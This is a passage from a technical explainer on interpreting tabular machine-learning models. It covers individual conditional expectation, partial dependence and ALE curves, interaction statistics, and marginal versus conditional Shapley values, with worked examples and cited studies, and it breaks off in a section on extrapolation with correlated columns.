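They found a more consequential case in a clinical trial on depression, in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Their model, a Bayesian sum of trees, used the treatment and 37 other columns to predict symptoms after 15 weeks. Switching the treatment did not change the predictions on average, but it changed those for individual patients by −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, a range they describe as highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted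 that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

Individual curves are easier to compare after centring, which means subtracting from each curve its value at a common point, usually the column's minimum. In the table for model B, the four curves start at different heights, but after centring all four are 0, 1, 2. Centred curves that coincide indicate that f has no interaction involving the column, at least on these rows, while curves that diverge show that it has one. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slopes of the curves to show where along the column the interaction occurs, and colour the curves by a second column to find out which other column is involved.

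### Two columns at a time

A two-way partial dependence plot sets two columns at once and shows the average prediction as a surface. Friedman used one for a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the rest of their chemistry. When either gallium or zirconium was at its lowest, the prediction hardly changed with the other. As either one increased, the other's effect grew.

Two-way ALE plots usually leave out the separate effects of the two columns and show only their interaction, which makes them easy to misread. In the hourly bicycle data, Apley and Zhu found that bad weather reduced predicted rentals most at rush hour. The interaction spanned about 110 rentals an hour, nearly as much as the weather's own effect. Around midnight, the interaction plot rises as the weather gets worse, but adding the separate effects back shows that worse weather lowers the network's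 prediction at every hour, though by less at midnight.

With 50 columns there are 1,225 pairs, too many to inspect by eye. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), which Friedman wrote with Bogdan Popescu, defines a statistic for ranking them:

H² = Σ [PD12 − PD1 − PD2]² / Σ PD12².

PD12 is the two-way partial dependence of the pair, PD1 and PD2 are the two single curves, and the sums run over the rows. Each function is first centred to average zero. H² is the share of the two-way surface's variance that the single curves do not capture. Model B has an H² of 0. For f = x1 · x2, with the columns as before, both single curves are flat and H² is 1. For f = x1 + x2 + x1 · x2, with variance 1 in each column, the surface has variance 3, of which the interaction contributes 1, so H² is one third.

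Because H² is a share, it can be large for an interaction that barely affects the predictions. If f = 10 x3 + 0.01 x1 · x2, the pair x1 and x2 has an H² of 1. Dividing by the variance of all the predictions instead gives about one in a million.

A high H² can also result from which of two similar functions the model happened to learn. Suppose the target depends on the square of x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Then x1² and x1 · x2 have a correlation of about 0.95, and a model could learn either of them with little loss of accuracy. H² would be 0 for a model that learned the square and 1 for one that learned the product. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H² with the values that arise without any true interaction. They fit a model that cannot contain interactions, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial targets, train the full model on those targets,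 and compute H² again. Repeating this many times shows how large H² gets by chance.

Goldstein and colleagues use similar artificial data to make 19 plots of individual curves and hide the real plot among them. If a viewer can pick out the real one, the evidence for an interaction is significant at the 5% level. The test is valid only if the viewer hasn't seen the real plot before. The researchers thought the real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial. For the acidity of white wine, they found only modest evidence of an interaction, although the individual curves had also suggested one.

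### Grid points, bins and thin data

If a curve is computed at evenly spaced points along a skewed column, such as income, most of the points fall where there are few rows. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommendation to place them at quantiles instead, so that equal numbers of rows lie between neighbouring points. A tree model's predictions jump at its splits, and a coarse grid makes these jumps look like gradual slopes.

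A curve looks equally solid along its whole length, even where it is based on almost no data. Friedman's simple remedy was to put tick marks along the axis at the column's deciles, which show where the data lie. Goldstein and colleagues also mark each individual curve with a dot at the row's actual value; the rest of the curve shows predictions for altered versions of that row. In their wine example, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines first fell with pH and then rose, but the rising stretch had no dots. They concluded that the network was extrapolating there, probably from the stronger wines.

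The main choice in ALE is the number of bins. With many narrow bins, each average comes from few rows and the curve becomes noisy. Wide bins smooth away real detail and move rows further from their actual values, which brings back some of the implausible combinations that ALE is meant to avoid. Quantile bins contain equal numbers of rows but can be very wide in the tail of a skewed column. *RHALE* (2023) proposes choosing the widths automatically, by enlarging a bin as long as the effects within it stay roughly constant. ALE has no individual curves because every bin contains different rows, and *RHALE* partly makes up for this by also showing how much the effects vary within each bin.

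ALE adds up differences between neighbouring categories, so it needs an order for categories that have no natural one, and the result depends on the order chosen. Partial dependence doesn't need an order.

Two programs can also draw different "partial dependence" curves for the same forest, because some use a shortcut that Friedman describes for tree models, which needs no pass over the data. At a split on the plotted column, the shortcut follows the branch that fits v. At any other split, it follows both branches, weighted by the fraction of training rows that went each way. Those fractions include only the rows that reached the split. If the tree has already split on the plotted column, those rows have similar values in that column, so with correlated columns the result moves towards the plain average.

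### How far to trust the exact shape

Importance scores are safer on held-out rows, but there is less reason to hold rows back for curves, because curves don't use the targets. Heiß and colleagues tested this in simulations with known answers. Computing the curves on training rows caused no noticeable bias, even for models that overfitted, and having more rows helped, especially for ALE. One setting had 1,250 rows, two columns with a correlation of 0.9 and boosted trees that were deliberately overfitted. They either used all the rows for both training and the curves, or trained on 80% of them and used the remaining 250 for the curves. The variance of the partial dependence curve for x2 was about the same either way (0.23 and 0.24), but that of the ALE curve rose from 0.10 to 0.60 with the 250 held-out rows, which left only two or three rows in each of the 100 bins.

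The simulations covered three artificial settings and two kinds of model, but the difference also has a mathematical explanation. The sampling error of partial dependence is proportional to 1/n, while that of ALE is roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of bins. Without interactions, the centred partial dependence curve has no sampling error, because all the individual curves have the same shape and one row is enough to determine it.

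A band around a curve can show either the spread of the individual curves or the uncertainty in the curve itself. The spread indicates interaction and does not shrink with more data. As with importance scores, recomputing the curve on other rows shows only the sampling error for one fixed model. Retraining shows the remaining variation, which is often larger. For one column in a simulation with well-tuned boosted trees, Heiß and colleagues attribute 96% of the variance of the partial dependence curve and about two thirds of the variance of the ALE curve to retraining, so a band that keeps the model fixed would have been far too narrow.

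They also recommend reducing this variance by splitting the rows into five parts, training five models that each leave out one part, computing each model's curve on the part it didn't see, and averaging the five curves. For the overfitted trees above, this cut the variance of the partial dependence curve for x2 from 0.23 to 0.13. The averaged curve no longer describes any single model, though, so it is more useful to a scientist interested in the data than to an auditor who has to report on one model.

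A band cannot show an error that every retrained model shares. In the same setting, with well-tuned boosted trees, the partial dependence curve for x1 had a mean squared error of 0.28, nearly all of it bias. The ALE curve's error, measured against its own true values, was 0.016.

### What a curve establishes about the learned function

If a partial dependence or ALE curve is not flat, f uses the column, because at least one row's prediction changed when only that column changed. But f can also use a column whose curve is flat, as with x1 · x2. Flat individual curves for every row are much better evidence that f ignores a column, although they cover only the combinations the analyst tried. The plain average can't show whether f uses a column or ignores it.

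Neither curve describes what happens to one particular row. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the ALE curve for living area climbs steadily from 30 to 200 square metres. The left end comes from small homes and the right end from large ones, so the climb is not the predicted gain from extending a small flat to 200 square metres with its other columns unchanged. (What an extension would do to the real price is a causal question, which needs further assumptions.)

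The two curves can differ a great deal. In the bicycle network, the partial dependence curve for the "feeling temperature" keeps rising beyond 40 °C, while the ALE curve peaks at about 26 °C and then falls. The ALE curve is easier to trust here because partial dependence averages over hours that combine a feeling temperature of 40 °C with the actual temperature of a winter day, and the training data contained no such hours. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve partly because it agrees with common sense, but that is a weaker reason, since the model may have learned a relationship that defies common sense.

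ALE has its own problem when columns both interact and correlate. The four rows from earlier show this if f = x1 · x2. In the lower bin for x1, rows 1 and 2 have x2 values of −1 and −2, so moving x1 from −2 to 0 changes their predictions by −2 and −4, or −3 on average. In the upper bin the average change is +3. The ALE curve is therefore V-shaped, even though each row's individual curve is a straight line and the partial dependence curve is flat. For normally distributed columns with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Apley and Zhu derive the ALE curve ½ρ(x1² − 1), a parabola that opens upwards if the correlation is positive and downwards if it is negative.

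Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a serious flaw. One of the examples there is

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.1 x1 · x2,

where x1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x2 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The partial dependence curve for x2 is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve is 0.14 at x2 = 40 and 0.86 at x2 = 60. With a correlation of −0.9, these two slopes swap places, even though f is the same. Grömping argues that ALE thus repeats the fault of the plain average, because the correlation brings another column's influence into the curve.

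The bend does reflect something real, however. When the correlation is 0.9, rows with an x2 of 40 have an average x1 of 6.4, so the average slope of f among them is −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14. ALE gives the average slope among rows with a particular x2, while partial dependence gives the average slope among all rows. Apley and Zhu call the dispute largely academic, since nobody should interpret single-column curves on their own when interactions are strong.

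*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, suggests using partial dependence if the two curves agree, because it is easier to interpret, and ALE if they don't. But if they differ by more than estimation error, either curve alone is incomplete. The two curves coincide for any additive f, so such a difference means that the column interacts with others somewhere in f, possibly only on combinations of values that never occur.

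Grömping instead proposes splitting the rows into groups by the correlated column, averaging the individual curves within each group, and drawing each average only over the values that occur in that group. In a table of 392 car models, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, and a random forest predicts miles per gallon from these and five other columns. When the cars are split into five groups by horsepower, predicted fuel economy falls steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly changes among the most powerful.

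## Dividing a prediction among its columns with Shapley values

Importance scores and averaged curves summarise many rows, but someone refused a loan wants to know why the model predicted a high risk for their application. Shapley values answer a version of this question by dividing the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the columns. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members.

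### Sharing out a payout

Suppose a shop makes 100 euros on days when only Ann works, 60 when only Ben works, 200 when both do, and nothing when it is closed. If Ann arrives first, she adds 100 and Ben then adds another 100. If Ben arrives first, he adds 60 and Ann then adds 140. Averaging over the two orders gives Ann 120 and Ben 80.

With d players, let v(S) be the payout that a group S earns without the others. The Shapley value of player j is

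φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what j adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. For three players, it is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the others alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

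For a model, the players are the columns and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the columns in S are known. With every column known, v is the prediction f(x). With none known, it is the average prediction. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

| Axiom | In the shop | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the payout | The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction |
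| Symmetry | Two people who add the same amount to every group get the same share | Two columns that change v equally, whatever else is known, get the same value |
| Dummy | Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing | A column that never changes v gets zero |
| Additivity | Shares from two shops add up to the shares from a joint business | The values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values |

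Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized the method under the name SHAP, which is also the name of their software. They replace some of the axioms with one called consistency, which says that if a model changes so that a column adds at least as much as before to every set of columns, that column's value must not fall.

The axioms apply to v and need not hold for f. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where the columns are independent and average 1 and 0, and consider a row in which both equal 2. The formula treats the columns identically, but their Shapley values are 1 and 2 respectively. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) find this reasonable in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, because the column further from its average moves the prediction further from the average prediction.

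### Filling in the missing columns

Most models can't make a prediction from half a row, so computing v(S) means filling in the columns outside S. There are two common ways to do this:

- The marginal version draws them from random rows, regardless of the known columns: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional version draws them from rows that are consistent with the known columns: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

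Many papers call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. When S contains one column, the marginal v is the height of the partial dependence curve at the row's value for that column, and the conditional v is the height of the plain average curve at the same value.

One row of the table with correlation 0.9, where both columns average zero, has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Model A's prediction is x1, and model B's is 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2.

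| | v, only x1 known | v, only x2 known | v, both known | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal, model B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, model A | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional, model B | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.225 | 0.275 |

Model A does not use x2, but the conditional version assigns it a value of 0.45. Rows with an x2 of 1 have an average x1 of 0.9, so learning x2 first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9. Learning x2 after x1 adds nothing, so its value is the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45.

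In model B, learning x2 after x1 lowers the expected prediction from 1.9 to 1.5, because the expected x2 is 1.8 when x1 is 2, but the actual x2 is 1. This drop is why x2's conditional Shapley value is only 0.275.

For a linear model, a column's marginal value is its weight times its distance from its average. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value for two columns with mean 0, variance 1, correlation ρ and weights β1 and β2:

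φ(1) = β1 x1 + (ρ/2)(β2 x1 − β1 x2).

The second term is zero if the columns are uncorrelated, and the two versions then agree.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they proposed approximating it by treating the columns as independent, which gives the marginal version. A "SHAP value" in a published analysis can therefore be either version.

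### The dispute over the two versions

Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is correct and that the definition it was meant to approximate is wrong. They distinguish a fact about the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered in the income field. However the facts affect one another, the entries cause the prediction, and changing one entry doesn't change the others. The values for the missing columns should therefore be drawn without regard to the known ones.

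In their example, two yes-or-no columns, x1 and x2, are always equal, and the model's prediction is x1. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5. The conditional version gives each column 0.25, even though the model ignores x2. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because knowing x2 changes the conditional v by revealing x1.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the conditional definition as correct and warn that treating columns as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They would consider (2, 0) for model A a poor estimate of (1.55, 0.45), while Janzing and colleagues would consider it exactly right.

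One argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one uses predictions on impossible rows. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where filling in columns can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband".

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters. In their artificial data, the 20 columns of a normal row were all close to 0 or all close to 1, and in an outlier the first five columns were close to the opposite value from the rest. They trained a detector that found every outlier, then checked whether those five columns got the five largest Shapley values. With the marginal version, they didn't for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.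 The marginal version filled in columns at random, which created more outliers, so it was comparing outliers with other outliers.

They also argue that two models that make the same predictions on every realistic row should get the same explanation. If the correlation between x1 and x2 were exactly 1, models A and B would make the same predictions on all such rows. For the row (2, 2), the conditional version gives both models Shapley values of (1, 1), while the marginal version gives A (2, 0) and B (1, 1).

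In a realistic example, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. The zero correctly shows that the new network hardly responds to the sex entry, but it is not evidence that the treatment of men and women has changed.

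Their third argument is that if a model predicts the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the columns in S, so the conditional Shapley values describe how informative the columns are in the data. They checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no columns by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns. Shapley values computed from the accuracies of these forests agreed with the conditional values of the single full forest.

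Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application. For the loan applicant, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending platform and set each applicant's columns to the average, one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This isn't strong evidence, because in a linear model the marginal value is by definition the change from setting a column to its average. (Whether attributions predict the effects of changes in other models is a separate question.)

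For the biologist, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with the marginal ranking, and it took seconds to train, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

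Conditional Shapley values can also reveal indirect links. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of mortality on health data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it still received credit under the conditional method because it is correlated with columns the model did use. This could help detect a model that uses substitutes for a forbidden column, though a table of correlations would often reveal them too.

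*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that fills in columns as the marginal version does but discards unrealistic rows. It needs a second model to recognise those rows, and it can still give credit to a column that f ignores. In the example with two equal columns, only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, so discarding the others gives x2 a credit of 0.25, as the conditional version does.

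The dispute is largely about which claim the analyst wants to make. Marginal values describe how f responds to its entries, including on rows that never occur. Conditional values describe what someone learns about the prediction from an entry, but they can't show whether f uses the column.

### Adding causal assumptions

Some variants use knowledge about which columns cause which. *Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over orders that put causes before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) can keep all the orders, but it fills in the missing columns with the values they would have if someone forced the known columns to take their current values.

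For model A and the row (2, 1), the results are:

| Assumption | Asymmetric | Causal, all orders |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| x2 causes x1 | (1.1, 0.9) | (1.55, 0.45) |

If x2 causes x1 and the model uses x1, asymmetric Shapley values give x2 credit for its effect on the prediction through x1. If a hidden common cause produces all of the correlation between x1 and x2, causal Shapley values are the same as marginal ones.

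Rozenfeld points out that the conditional values, (1.55, 0.45), are the average of (2, 0) and (1.1, 0.9). In effect, the conditional version is the average of the results from assuming, in turn, that each column causes the other. Rozenfeld concludes that using it confuses correlation with causation and that nobody should use it for correlated columns. This is a good argument against interpreting conditional values causally, but describing what one column reveals about the prediction requires no causal assumption.

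Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the causal variants are hard to use in practice because analysts rarely know the causal structure. A wrong causal diagram can change a column's Shapley value as much as the choice between the marginal and conditional versions does.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME

The exact formula needs v for every set of columns, which means 1,024 sets for ten columns and more than a billion for thirty. With 100 rows to draw from, the marginal version can take 102,400 model predictions to explain one prediction of a ten-column model.

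KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model and uses only a sample of the sets:

1. Draw random sets of columns.
2. For each set S, keep the row's own values in S, fill in the other columns from the reference rows, and average the predictions to estimate v(S).
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which columns are in S. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

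The weight of a set with s of the d columns is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten columns, a set of one or nine columns has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up to the right total. KernelSHAP normally estimates marginal values, and because the sets are random, the results vary somewhat between runs.

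Aas and colleagues adapted KernelSHAP to the conditional version by changing how it fills in columns. This is difficult because few rows match the known values exactly. For example, Chen, Covert and colleagues note that perhaps only one person in the data has a height of 5.879 feet. Researchers can instead use similar rows, assume a convenient distribution such as the normal, or train another model to supply the missing values or predict v directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses tabular foundation models for this.

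TreeSHAP is a faster method for trees. It handles each tree separately and combines the results, which the additivity axiom allows. One version computes the marginal values exactly for a given set of reference rows. The other, called path-dependent, approximates the conditional values without reference rows. When a tree splits on an unknown column, this version averages over both branches, much as Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence does.

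The path-dependent values can be far from the true conditional ones. A tree contains no information about columns it never splits on, so this version gives them a value of zero, whatever they are correlated with. In Frye and colleagues' drug survey, this version's results were closer to the marginal values. Aas and colleagues found that it could be very inaccurate when columns were dependent.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an earlier method that approximates the model near a given row rather than dividing the prediction among the columns. It creates altered versions of the row, gets the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how LIME defines "close" and needn't satisfy the Shapley axioms.

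Aas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of car crashes. Shapley values explain how a driver's predicted risk differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers. The contrast is sharpest at a peak, such as x = 1 in the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so the model's only column has a Shapley value of 2 at the peak. A linear model fitted close to that point, as in LIME, has a slope of about zero.

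### Reference rows and the output scale

Every Shapley value is a comparison with the reference data, the rows used to fill in missing columns. For model A and an x1 of 2, the marginal value is 2 if x1 averages 0 in the reference rows. If the analyst chooses rows where x1 averages 2, the value is 0, even though the model and the prediction are unchanged. A bank could legitimately compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those who got loans, depending on the question it wants to answer.

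Some methods use a single reference row, often all zeros. Chen, Covert and colleagues use a linear model with a gender column to show that the Shapley values can then depend on how a column is coded. If the column codes men as 0, a man's gender gets a value of 0. If it codes men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model, his gender gets −10. Using the average row avoids this problem in a linear model, but that row may describe someone who is half male and half female, which is a strange input for a more flexible model.

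The values also depend on which output the analyst explains, such as a classifier's probability p or its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the explained row differs from the reference row in only one column, and that difference adds 2 to the log odds. On the log-odds scale, the column's Shapley value is 2 whatever the reference row's probability. On the probability scale, it is 38 percentage points if the reference row's probability is 50%, but less than 2 points if that probability is 98%.

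A model can also be additive in log odds but have interactions in probabilities. Software for boosted trees often computes Shapley values in log odds, which are unfamiliar to most readers, and a chart of the values may not state the scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist that includes the reference and the definition of v. An analyst should also state the output scale.

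### Interactions and global rankings

Shapley values include interactions but don't show them separately. Take

f = x1 + x2 + x1 · x2,

with independent columns that average zero. For the row (2, 1), the prediction is 5 and the values are 3 and 2. Each column gets its own contribution plus half of the interaction, which is 2. The additive model 1.5 x1 + 2 x2 also gives this row values of 3 and 2, so the explanation can't distinguish the two models.

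Other rows can reveal the difference between the two models. In the row (2, −1), x1 still gets a Shapley value of 3 in the additive model, but only 1 in the model with the interaction. A SHAP dependence plot shows such differences by plotting a column's entries against its Shapley values over many rows. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which, among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of nearly the same age had both positive and negative Shapley values for age. You can therefore learn little from a single value about how the model uses that column.

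These plots don't show which other column is involved in an interaction, and with conditional Shapley values the points can spread out even when there is no interaction. For example, Model A ignores x2, but its conditional value for x1 is x1 − 0.45 x2, which varies with x2.

To rank the columns of a whole model, analysts commonly average the absolute Shapley values over the rows. For models A and B this gives:

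| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model A | 0.80 | 0 |
| Marginal, model B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Conditional, model A | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Conditional, model B | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In model B the columns tie in the Shapley ranking, although their permutation importances were 0.55 and 0.45. The Shapley ranking doesn't use the target, so a useless column can rank high if the model has memorised noise.

The average also hides how the values are distributed. A column that moves the prediction by 10 in one row out of 100 and does nothing in the others has the same score, 0.1, as a column that moves every prediction by 0.1. For a bank looking for rare but serious errors, the first column matters much more. Taking absolute values also removes the information about whether a column raised or lowered each prediction.

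Frye and colleagues compute Shapley values for the probability that the model gives to each row's actual class, then average them across rows, keeping their signs. The averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, where accuracy means the average probability given to the right class. With the marginal version, a column can get a negative share even if it helps on real rows, because the calculation gives too much weight to unrealistic rows. They found a large negative share in a model that predicts the age of abalone from closely related measurements of size and weight.

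Global scores should also come with a measure of uncertainty. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two current packages for conditional scores, shapr and xplainfi, don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees. The paper derives such intervals for a score based on the variance of the predictions.

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

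*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. It finds fault with both versions, because one requires a model of how all the columns are related and the other depends on predictions for unrealistic rows.

Chen, Covert and colleagues reply that every way of measuring importance has this difficulty when columns are correlated. Even a linear model's coefficients can then change a lot without affecting its accuracy. The reply is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for Shapley values.

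A more specific objection is that conditional values can change when a column is duplicated. Suppose someone adds x3, an exact copy of x2. Model A still uses only x1, so its predictions don't change, but the conditional values for the row (2, 1) change from (1.55, 0.45) to (1.40, 0.30, 0.30). The value of x1 falls because x1 now comes after x2 or its copy in two thirds of the orders, instead of half. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different numbers for a sensitive column, depending on whether the auditors included a duplicate of it.

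The marginal values stay at 2 for x1 and 0 for the others, so this objection applies only to the conditional version. If the analyst retrains the model and it divides its weight between the copies, the marginal values change too, but because f has changed. Aas and colleagues suggest reporting dependent columns as groups. Adding up the values afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because x2 and its copy together get 0.60 instead of the original 0.45. Treating them as one player from the start restores the 0.45, but the analyst has to decide which columns belong together. The asymmetric version doesn't restore it. If the analyst knows that x2 causes its copy, x3, then x3 gets zero, but x2 gets the whole 0.60 and x1 still gets 1.40.

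Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom. They quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. If f is the product of d independent columns that average zero, every column gets the same value, f(x)/d. With f = x1 · x2 and the row (4, 0.5), both columns get 1, although the first entry is far from its average and the second is close to it. The equal split is defensible because neither column alone changes the expected prediction. But it will mislead a reader who expects the more extreme entry to get more credit.

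*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews cases in which columns that are irrelevant to a prediction get non-zero values. It is easy to construct one with two independent yes-or-no columns, each equal to 1 half the time:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row (1, 1), x1 = 1 alone guarantees a prediction of 1, whatever x2 is. Yet x1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and x2 gets −0.5. The average prediction is 1.5. Learning x1 = 1 lowers the expected prediction by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0. Learning x2 = 1 lowers the expected prediction by 1 if it comes first, because it rules out the prediction of 4, and changes nothing if it comes second, which averages to −0.5. The values correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average, but they don't show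 which entries are enough to produce the prediction. Switching between the marginal and conditional versions wouldn't help, because they give the same values when the columns are independent.

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) questions the equal weighting of small and large sets of columns. It considers a column more influential if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the actual one. Suppose f = 0.5 x1 + x2, the correlation is 0.6, and the row is (1.5, −0.5). The prediction is 0.25. Knowing only x1 gives an expected prediction of 1.65, and knowing only x2 gives −0.65, which is closer. But the conditional Shapley values are 1.275 and −1.025, so x1 ranks first. Kwon and Zou propose learning the weights from the data, which gives up the efficiency axiom. The new weights do better in their experiments by this same criterion, so the result matters mainly to someone who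 wants a short list of columns that nearly reproduces a prediction.

Kumar and colleagues also object that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, whereas Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not correspond to any real case. Choosing reference rows that match the question partly answers this objection, for example by comparing a rejected loan applicant with applicants who got loans.

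Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who used the SHAP software. Many of the data scientists did not understand what the values represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

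## Dealing with correlated columns and rows that never occur

Permutation importance, partial dependence and marginal Shapley values all run the model on rows in which some values have been replaced. If the columns are correlated, many of these rows are unlike any in the training data. In the table with a correlation of 0.9, only one real row in 370 has x1 and x2 more than 1.34 apart. Shuffling x1 raises that share to about a third.

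Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, point out that shuffling a pregnancy column in a table that also records sex creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, raises a similar concern about young workers with long tenure.

Training fits f to the training rows, and held-out rows test it in the same region of feature space. Neither constrains what f predicts for a row that never occurs, such as one describing a pregnant man. That prediction is an extrapolation, and it depends on how this type of model behaves away from its training data.

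### Four rules with perfect accuracy

In a simple example dataset, two yes-or-no inputs always equal each other and the target. Half the rows are (0, 0) with target 0, and half are (1, 1) with target 1. Four rules predict this target without error. The last two columns of the table give the permutation importance of each input under each rule, measured as the rise in the share of wrong predictions.

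| Predict 1 if | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shuffling x1 gives half the rows the wrong value. Under the "both" rule, this causes errors only where the target is 1, because a row with target 0 still has an x2 of 0 and is still predicted as 0. A quarter of all predictions are therefore wrong. The "either" rule also gets a quarter of all predictions wrong, all on rows with target 0. The two rules have identical importances even though they disagree on every row where x1 and x2 differ.

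There are only two kinds of mixed row, and a rule can predict 0 or 1 for each, so exactly four rules are perfectly accurate. More data of the same kind would not favour any of them. Which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm, for example on which column a decision tree happens to test first.

Marginal Shapley values have the same problem. For the row (1, 1) they are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), exactly like the importances. Partial dependence does separate the last two rules. As x1 goes from 0 to 1, the curve rises from 0 to 0.5 for "both" and from 0.5 to 1 for "either".

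All of these numbers correctly describe the four functions. They matter if the two entries can go wrong separately, for example because a clerk mistypes one, since mixed rows will then occur and the rules will treat them differently. If mixed rows can't occur, the four rules will always give the same predictions in practice, and an analyst who reports that the outcome depends on x1 and not on x2 is reporting an accident of training. A model's builder can also exploit the numbers' dependence on unseen rows to get a more convenient explanation.

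### What forests and neural networks do outside the data

Researchers had noticed for years that forests give correlated columns high permutation scores. Hooker and Mentch offered extrapolation as the explanation, and a later version of the paper, published in 2021 with Zhou as a third author, made the criticism widely known. Their main simulation has ten columns, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target

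Y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0 x6 + 0.5 x7 + 0.8 x8 + 1.2 x9 + 1.5 x10 + noise.

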